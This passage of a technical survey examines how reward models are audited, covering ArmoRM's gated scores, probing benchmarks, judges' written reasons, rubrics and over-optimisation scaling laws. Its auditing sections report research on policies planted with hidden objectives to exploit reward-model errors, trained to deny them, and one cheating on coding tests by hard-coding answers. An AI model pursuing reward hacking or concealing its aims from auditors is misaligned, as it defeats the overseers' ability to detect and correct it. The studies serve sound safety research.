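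Each labelled score in ArmoRM is a linear probe, like the ones McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero. Unlike those probes, ArmoRM's affect the model's result, because it adds their outputs together to get the reward.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, which is itself one of the 19. To correct this, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

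$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. A small gating network then reads the activation at the end of the prompt and produces 19 weights $g_i$, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reward is

$$R=\sum_i g_i(\text{prompt})\,r_i'$$

The gating network learns from ordinary comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss, while everything else stays frozen.

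Suppose the only labels are helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and let $\lambda$ be 0.5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. When one user asks for help with an equation, the gate puts 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety. When another asks how to make a poisonous gas, the gate puts 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety.

| Prompt and response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Corrected helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
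|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation: worked solution | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Equation: refusal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Gas: instructions | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Gas: refusal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

With the first prompt's weights, the instructions for making the gas would have scored 0.55 and the refusal 0.19. A fixed set of weights that suits homework can be dangerous for other prompts, which is why the model has a gate. The gate also changes the penalty for length. One more unit of verbosity lowers the score by 0.45 points for the equation prompt and 0.1 for the gas prompt.

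### Reading the real weights

The real weights are harder to make sense of. ArmoRM's model card, by the same researchers, lists the three largest in magnitude for the question "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" They are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following.

Training does not push the gate to give more weight to scores whose names fit the prompt. For example, the model also produces a code-complexity score for a list of adjectives, and if that number helps predict which list people prefer, the gate will use it. The gate is a network with about six million parameters, so a reader can see how much weight it gives each score but not why.

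On the original RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX, 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain over FsfairX came on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat (65.1 to 76.8). Unlike the small decision trees described earlier, the labels evidently didn't reduce accuracy. Whether they improved it is less clear, because the gate's training data included 80,000 comparisons of mathematical reasoning steps and the paper has no test of an ordinary single head trained on the same data.

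### Do the 19 scores match their labels?

RewardBench tests only the total score. A good total doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate and correctly labelled, because the gate can give a faulty score little weight and a mislabelled score can still improve the total. This argument comes from an unreviewed 2026 audit, which also ran four tests on the individual scores.

The first measured how much the scores overlap, using 1,600 responses from 800 comparisons in a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Of the 171 pairs of scores, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94, so raising the weight on one in effect raises the weight on both.

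The second test used classifiers trained to predict from the final activation whether each score was above its median. They were right 74% to 92% of the time. Each score is by definition a weighted sum of that activation, so a linear classifier was bound to do well whatever the score measures. The accuracy therefore doesn't support the audit's interpretation that the model had learnt something real for every label.

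The third tested whether the scores overlap because their weight vectors $w_i$ point the same way. They mostly don't, and similarity between the vectors explained only 28% of the variation in the correlations. The rest presumably comes from the activations. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the first number in the activation has ten times the standard deviation of the second, the two scores have a correlation of 0.98.

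The last test checked how often each score was higher for the response that people preferred. Only one of the 19 scores reached the audit's pass mark of 65% on the 800 comparisons, but 17 did on RewardBench. The audit then used HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities, and selected pairs of responses that differed clearly in one quality and little in the other four.

| Label | Agreement on the 800 comparisons | Agreement on pairs chosen for this quality |
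|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The audit concludes that the test caused the poor results in the first column, which seems right. The 39% for verbosity means only that people usually preferred the response with the lower verbosity score, which is not evidence that the label is wrong. Helpfulness could similarly fall below 50% if many of the 800 comparisons were about harm, because people may prefer a refusal even when it is the less helpful response.

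The second column is the fairer test. In it, the labels for verbosity and complexity hold up well, though complexity had only 35 pairs. The other three labels are much weaker. On the pairs chosen for helpfulness, four other scores did slightly better than the helpfulness score itself. HelpSteer2 also favours ArmoRM, which learnt these five labels from the dataset's predecessor.

The results for the other 14 scores are hard to use. The audit reports figures for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which is among the 19 names on the model card. Its figures for safety may therefore belong to another score.

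### Probing models that have no labels

Most reward models have a single head, but an auditor can still fit probes to their final activations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) turned this into a benchmark, MRMBench, which covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each one, they kept the reward model frozen, trained a small classifier on about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, and tested it on about 1,000 others. The easy version has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

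No reward model ranked near the top on all six qualities. The best of the 8-billion-parameter models averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one.

Some of the figures may reflect the classifiers more than the reward models. Five reward models got exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, as they would if the classifier gave every response the most common label. In the hard version, two models got about 21% on coherence, well below the 33% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the classifier failed to train.

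Wang, Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. For every quality, probe accuracy and the policy's win rate had a correlation above 0.8. But training on more comparisons should improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that the better of two models trained on equal amounts of data would score higher on the benchmark.

Their second method tries to explain a single score. It groups labelled responses into clusters by their activations, finds the centre of each cluster, and measures how far a new response's activation lies from each centre. They take a short distance to the harmlessness centres as a sign that the reward relied on harmlessness. But distance only shows how similar the activations are. If $w=(1,0)$, changing the activation's second number can change its distance from the centres without affecting the reward.

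The distances work better as a warning. When Wang, Huo and colleagues discarded training samples that were far from every centre, the policy won 62.5% of comparisons against its starting point, compared with about 57% when they discarded no samples and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random.

### Reward models that write their reasons

A reward model can write an explanation in ordinary language instead of giving a number for each label. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls a reward model generative if its reward is text. Typically, the model reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique of each and ends with a verdict, which a program extracts. Developers often train such a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the human choice and 0 otherwise.

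That reward doesn't depend on the critique. The network computes its verdict from all the preceding text, including the two responses, so it can reach the verdict through computation that the critique doesn't describe.

Some designs separate the text from the reward further. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a language model writes its own rubric, evaluates each response against it and writes a score out of 10. A scalar reward model then reads all of this and computes a reward from its activations just before each written score. The text influences this reward, but the reward, not the written score, trains the policy.

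### Comparing the reasons with those of experts

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of a human expert's reasons a judge also gives. They took comparisons for which experts had explained their choices and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into three to seven separate points. The judge listed five reasons before its verdict. Another language model then paired these reasons with the expert's points, using each reason at most once, and the score was the share of the expert's points that were matched.

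In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred response B and made four points, including that response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini also picked B. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini instead praised B's emoji and credited B with a heading that claimed the text was under 100 characters.

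The best of 19 language models found only about 40% of the experts' points. The scoring makes this result look worse than it is, because a judge that gives five reasons can't match seven points, and it gets no credit for a sound reason that the expert left out.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a model with rewards only for correct verdicts, the share of points it found fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of its reasons. They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so the model had to do well on both. The share of points it found rose to 37.2%, and its accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone.

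They call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a system that pretends to share its designers' goals, and these experiments don't involve pretence. Agreement with an expert also doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the verdict. When the team rewarded only good reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

*EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on human critiques and uses a similar check with a penalty for padding. A critique that makes $a$ claims, $M$ of which match the expert's $h$ points, scores $2M/(a+h)$. If it matches three of the expert's four points, it scores 0.5 with eight claims and 0.75 with four.

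### Planting a cue

An experimenter can test whether a judge's stated reasons include what changed its verdict by introducing a possible cause and checking whether the reasons mention it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues did this in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), using six general language models as judges. They added a false label to each response in a pair, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" for one and a date of 1950 for the other, and then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories.

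If a judge picks the first response 65% of the time when it has the 2025 label and 35% of the time when it has the 1950 label, the shift is 30 percentage points. The table gives the shift and the share of written reasons that mention the label.

| Judge | Material | Label | Shift | Reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answers | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Answers | Date | 32 | 57% |
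| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Author's education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Answers | Author's ethnicity | 3 | 46% |

An auditor who read only GPT-4o's or Claude's reasons would not have suspected that the date mattered. The last row shows the opposite error. Qwen's reasons often mentioned ethnicity, which barely affected its choices. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study that used the same two measures, found no mention of the planted label in any condition.

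These experiments are a harsh test of written reasons. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice first and a brief reason afterwards, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. A model that writes a long critique before its verdict might do better. The judges were also general-purpose models, several of them now old, and had not been trained as reward models. A date is sometimes relevant to a factual answer, although a judge that relies on it should mention it in its written reason.

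A more direct way to test models that write a critique before giving a verdict is to edit the critique. The experimenter could change "response A gets the date wrong" to "response B gets the date wrong" and let the model continue from there. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on that sentence.

### Rubrics that a person can edit

A rubric specifies the reasons for a score in advance. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and a designer writes three criteria for scoring the answer.

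| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can interfere with the tablets | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **5** | **10** |

This is as easy to inspect and adjust as Shannon's formula. Raising plain language from 2 points to 6 would give A 8 points and B 9, so B would overtake A despite lacking the warning. The designer can see this before training. In ArmoRM, by contrast, changing what "helpfulness" means requires new ratings and another regression.

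Specific criteria can also improve training. *AutoRubric* (2025) describes models that learn to reason about images, with a rubric for each problem. Removing the rubrics but keeping the judge lowered both answer accuracy and a stricter measure that accounts for the reasoning. That measure covers the policy's reasoning, though, so the result doesn't show whether the judge applied the criteria correctly.

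The language model that marks each criterion can still be wrong. If it mistakes a vague remark in answer B for the warning, B's total rises from 5 to 10. Such an error is easy to find because the model marks yes where a person would mark no. An auditor can have people mark a sample of answers against each criterion and count the disagreements, which is impossible with a single unexplained number. Auditors could also try planted labels, since a judge that favours educated authors might favour them on every criterion.

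Answer C has a different problem. Suppose it meets all three criteria but supports its warning with a study that doesn't exist. It still gets full marks, because no criterion covers invented sources. Once somebody notices, adding one takes a minute. Until then, the rubric doesn't penalize a policy for inventing studies, and training will encourage the policy to invent them if a convincing citation makes the judge more likely to accept the warning.

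## Do audits find planted flaws and predict what training produces?

Nobody has a complete list of a real reward model's faults, so nobody can fully grade an audit of one. Several research groups have therefore planted faults in models and had people or programs look for them. The best-known of these exercises was about errors in reward models, but the model investigated was a policy.

### The hidden-objective exercise

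In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invented 52 errors that a reward model might make. One was to give a high score to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, on documents claiming that reward models really make these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

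The resulting policy also exploited errors that the second stage had left out. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents say reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the policy had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit this.

Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the policy, three with a sample of its training data and one without any. After some open-ended work, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with data answered correctly. Access to the model also varied between teams, so the missing data may not fully explain the fourth team's failure.

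The teams chatted with the policy, listed its oddities, and asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening words of its answers, which sometimes got it to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Their breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the errors, after which they could read the list of errors or ask the policy for it.

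One researcher on the best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder to find those documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the policy sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. Anthropic later found that a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, worked just as well with the same sentence as the query.

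The SAE did have an advantage when the starting point was an omelette recipe that strangely included chocolate. A semantic search with the recipe returned only more recipes. But while the policy was writing the recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside the ones for cooking, and switching the error features on and off showed that they caused the policy to add the chocolate.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the policy from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could practise auditing it. The hidden objective was harder to expose in their version. Making Anthropic's policy write the user's side of the conversation exposed the objective in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a description of the assistant exposed it in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the rebuilt version.

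One SAE feature was active where the copy exploited an error, such as by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. In the original Llama model, it responds mostly to technical and scientific text, so a label based on that text would have been little help. The researchers ran no auditing teams and don't know whether anyone would have found the answer by using the feature.

### What carries over to reward models

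Much of what the teams did is impossible with a scalar reward model, which can't chat, rate its own character or complete a sentence. Auditing one is easier in one respect, though, because it can't give false answers about its aims and the auditor doesn't have to overcome any training to conceal them.

The training data is probably important for finding real faults too, but Anthropic cautions that in its own exercise a short set of documents explained everything that was wrong with the policy, and that real faults seldom come with such documents. If annotators slightly preferred longer answers, for example, the evidence would be spread over thousands of comparisons, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

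### Biases injected into reward-model scores

Wang and colleagues, whose automated search found the preference for triple spaces, planted biases in a reward model's scores. They chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. Their search looks for attributes that raise the reward model's score and lower a judge's, so they used one reward model in both roles. They added $b$ points for the planted attribute when it served as the reward model and subtracted $b$ when it served as the judge. They also added random noise to both scores, then checked whether the language model that proposes attributes identified the planted one.

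For the opening words, it often did so even when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. This result is less encouraging if the scores contained almost no trace of the bias, because the language model must then have proposed it mainly on the basis of the responses themselves, as Wang and colleagues also suspect. Friendly openings, headings and lists are common habits of chatbots, and a language model may well propose them whatever the scores are. A planted preference for something less familiar, such as triple spaces, would have been a harder test.

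The test also used only ten attempts per setting, so eight successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search has probably not missed any obvious and widespread bias, which seems fair if they mean biases that are obvious to a language model.

They also looked for SAE features that wrongly raise the score. They report, without giving figures, that this was less fruitful, but they still think it deserves further study.

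### AuditBench: tools inside and outside the model

Larger benchmarks compare such tools directly, though again on policies rather than reward models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each policy not to confess, which produced 56 policies in total.

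The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the policy and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right. The table gives success rates over all 56 policies, with 16 attempts on each.

| Extra tool | Uses internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts | No | 53.2% |
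| Completing a given opening, many prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. The same three techniques scored no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the gain came largely from the number and variety of prompts.

Tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of policies, but lowered it by three to four points on the policies with the stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit overall. Their one clear success was on one of the easier policies, where the agent detected the opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting. It detected the opposition in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two many-prompt tools.

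A tool can also give an auditing agent accurate evidence that the agent fails to use. For a policy trained to cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A human auditor, or a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, might have made better use of the clue.

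### Pando: models that can't explain themselves

These results favour outside testing partly because the policies can answer in words, while a scalar reward model outputs only a number. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of models with planted clinical biases, reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model put its bias into words and how often an outside audit found it.

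Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each copy followed its own hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learnt to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learnt to explain them falsely, and a third were not trained to explain them. An auditing program saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. The table gives its accuracy, with margins of error of about 2 points.

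| Extra information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient for each fact | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The first column is the closest to a scalar reward model. Gradients helped a little there, and relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea, helped somewhat more. SAEs and circuit tracing added nothing reliable. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to each fact. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the relevance scores, but about 2% or less in the SAE scores. The SAE features described what the input was about, which the auditor could already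 see.

The advantage of relevance patching was about 10 points when the auditor saw only three decisions, and it shrank as the number of decisions grew. An auditor can easily score thousands of responses with a reward model, so the advantage might be small in practice. But free text doesn't come with a list of ten facts to vary, so gradients could help an auditor decide what to vary first. None of these benchmarks includes this comparison on a reward model.

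### Why planted flaws may flatter the tools

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases, then gave another language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour.

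Three tools that read activations, one of them an SAE, did not improve these predictions, though all three kinds had helped in earlier exercises with planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues think they helped earlier because planting a flaw through narrow training leaves something out of place in the activations. For example, an auditor notices features about reward models when they appear in an omelette recipe. But when a model misreads "max" and "min", the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them.

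A reward model's preference for long answers, learnt from a whole dataset of comparisons, probably resembles the second case more than the first. If so, the SAE's successes on planted flaws are a poor guide to what it would find in a reward model. But the experiment allowed only tools that read activations, because changing the activations would come close to running the edit itself, so its results aren't evidence against methods that remove a direction and measure the score again.

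### From a fault in the reward to a habit in the policy

Whether a policy will learn to exploit a real fault in a reward model depends partly on how likely the exploiting responses were before training and how much reward they receive. Developers usually train the policy to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the starting policy. If training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

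Suppose a fraction $q$ of the starting policy's responses to a prompt have some attribute, which earns $b$ extra points when nothing else changes. Suppose these responses also score $d$ points higher for other reasons, such as being better written, and that the scores are otherwise spread in the same way. Then the fraction after training, $q'$, satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\;e^{(b+d)/\beta}$$

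Let $\beta=0.2$ and $d=0$. Wang and colleagues measured a bias of 0.41 points for triple spaces on one topic, which multiplies the odds by about 8. An attribute that starts in 20% of responses would end in 66% of them. One that starts in one response in a million would end in about eight in a million, too few for users to notice. This agrees with their warning that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. But their 2.5-point bias towards invented details would take an attribute from one response in a million to about one in five.

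Real training doesn't reach this ideal, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. They do show that to make a prediction, an auditor needs to know both how strong the bias is and how often the policy already produces the attribute. Most audits of reward models measure only the strength of the bias.

The formula also contains $d$, which an audit with matched pairs deliberately removes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that a reward model with no bias on a keyword test can still amplify a bias if the biased responses tend to be better. An auditor can catch some of this with best-of-N sampling, by comparing how often an attribute appears in the chosen responses with how often it appears in all the sampled responses. This comparison reflects both $b$ and $d$ and requires no training.

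### Experiments that went on to a policy

Few audits have gone this far, and their results are mixed. Fein and colleagues found that removing length bias barely changed best-of-64 accuracy on maths problems for four of the five reward models they tested. Beigi and colleagues greatly reduced reward hacking by removing suspicious features, but only for kinds of hacking they already knew about.

Predictions based on an audit can overestimate the harm a flaw will do or miss a harm entirely. Michaud and colleagues correctly found a false rule in a learned reward, but it did the policy little harm. In Lamparth's experiment with a length penalty, an auditor who had checked only the length bias would have predicted the shorter answers but missed the overconfidence.

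The replication of Anthropic's policy is a clearer test because the researchers knew every flaw in the reward. Sheshadri and colleagues scored each response by how many of the invented errors it exploited, and excluded five errors from the training data. A policy trained with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses also exploited those five, while one trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses generalised to them much less. Both policies had already been trained on the same documents about reward models.

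Even a perfect audit of that reward would not have listed the five extra behaviours, because none of them increased the reward. An auditor would have needed to know what text the policy had been trained on and which training method came next to predict them.

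## What changes as reward models get larger

The policy that Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt for auditing practice had 70 billion parameters, but the reward models whose internals researchers examined in the studies above had at most about 8 billion. Developers have released reward models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, and the leading companies rarely publish the size of theirs, so it matters which findings from small models hold for large ones.

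Larger reward models could be harder to audit because they have more parts to explain, they may reward more kinds of behaviour that need testing, and outsiders may be unable to obtain or run them. Researchers have measured some of these effects at more than one size, but much of what people expect of larger reward models is extrapolation. The most careful measurements show that a policy can train further against a larger reward model before the policy's responses get worse.

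### Over-optimisation at different sizes

When a policy is optimised too far against a reward model, its responses start to get worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to represent. This is called over-optimisation. Measuring it takes more judgements than people can supply, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

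They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, and wrote $d$ for its square root. For best-of-N sampling the divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

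A higher $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster, and a higher $\beta$ makes it turn down sooner. Under the best-of-N formula, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, it peaks at 0.83 when N is about 43, and choosing from more responses than that makes the result worse. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 raises the peak to 1.25 and moves it to about N = 1,400.

Larger proxies had lower $\beta$. The coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so $\beta$ accounted for the whole effect of size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

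"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests an explanation for the two coefficients. Optimisation partly selects for random error in the proxy, which slows the gold score's rise but can't make it fall. The fall, which $\beta$ measures, comes mainly from responses unlike any in the training data, such as answers far longer than those annotators compared. On this reading, a lower $\beta$ means that larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses.

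More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than the one with 1.2 billion, but over-optimised no faster.

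These results come from a favourable setting. The gold model had the same architecture as the proxies, so the largest proxy may have done well partly because it resembled the gold model. The setup also leaves out human annotators' mistakes, because the gold model's scores are taken as the truth. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating, since a more capable policy might learn to manipulate its reward model deliberately and break the trend. Their largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, which is small for a reward model today.

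### Later tests of the same question

Later experiments of this kind have not extended the comparison between sizes very far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, and replaces the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula fits well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper also reports that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. If the same is true of reward models, the faults that remain in large ones may be harder to describe briefly, although nobody has shown this.

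Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. With error-free labels, this curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation at each proxy size. The curve flattens quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.5 to 3.6, and then doubling the data adds only about 9% as much.

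They fitted each size separately, so the results show that the same law holds at three sizes, but not whether larger proxies over-optimise less. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They also used the gold score to pick the best N, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

Their theory gives an upper limit on the improvement. If the rewards of possible responses have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy's divergence is at most $K$, the average gain is at most

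$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.01$, the data limit is 2.3 for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000. The limit doesn't depend on the parameter count, because the proof covers every way of fitting a proxy. But the proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalise to new responses, and the most obvious way for a larger model to help is by generalising better.

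The effect of size is less clear in tests of released models. In *HARVE* (2026), eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters had to choose between a good response and one designed to exploit a known weakness. They chose the good response 68% to 84% of the time on average, and every model did poorly in at least one category. In most categories, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did worse than Skywork models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models differ in training data as well as size, so this shows only that an auditor can't assume the larger of two reward models is more robust.

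Skywork's two Qwen-based models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, make a closer comparison. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, the larger model favoured a user's wrong suggestion less often. It also lost less accuracy when the correct answer began with a hedge, but slightly more when the correct answer was padded. Size seems to have reduced some biases but not others, at least in this pair.

Extra computation at scoring time may also help less than expected for reward models that write out their reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which these models beat answer-only models on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them. This is some evidence against the idea that held-out accuracy predicts robustness, for which Gao and colleagues had found only weak support.

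### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model's base model is trained on far more text than the comparisons that are later used to train the reward model. Christian and colleagues investigated how far the base model's preferences persist after that later training. They reused the ten reward models (2 to 27 billion parameters) from their earlier search of one-word answers. Four are built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family.

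This time they used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. Each reward model scored words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of human values. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, as expected if they reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion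 words and 2.3 agency words.

Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. On the positive questions, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models favoured the words more whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so these may be preferences for the words themselves.

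Comparing the ten models can't separate the effect of the base model from that of size, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Some of the models also share a developer. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the words as answers, and found the pattern in both the original pretrained versions and those trained to follow instructions.

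### Training new reward models on the same data

The researchers also trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings. One pair learnt from about 77,000 comparisons published by Skywork. The gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed the same. Each model had moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of words like "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its ranking of "compromises" and "marriages".

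Other pairs were trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap. That threshold isn't general, because a model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one and still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons.

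Two released models in the GRM series, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still had a striking gap between them after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training recipe is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the base model's preferences too. Christian and colleagues say that separating the two effects would take further experiments. Their own runs may also understate what training can change, because they used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts the network only through small added matrices.

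Reward models trained on identical comparisons had different preferences, so a developer who audits only the comparisons would miss those differences. One precaution that takes little compute is to train small reward models from two base models on the same data and look at where their scores disagree.

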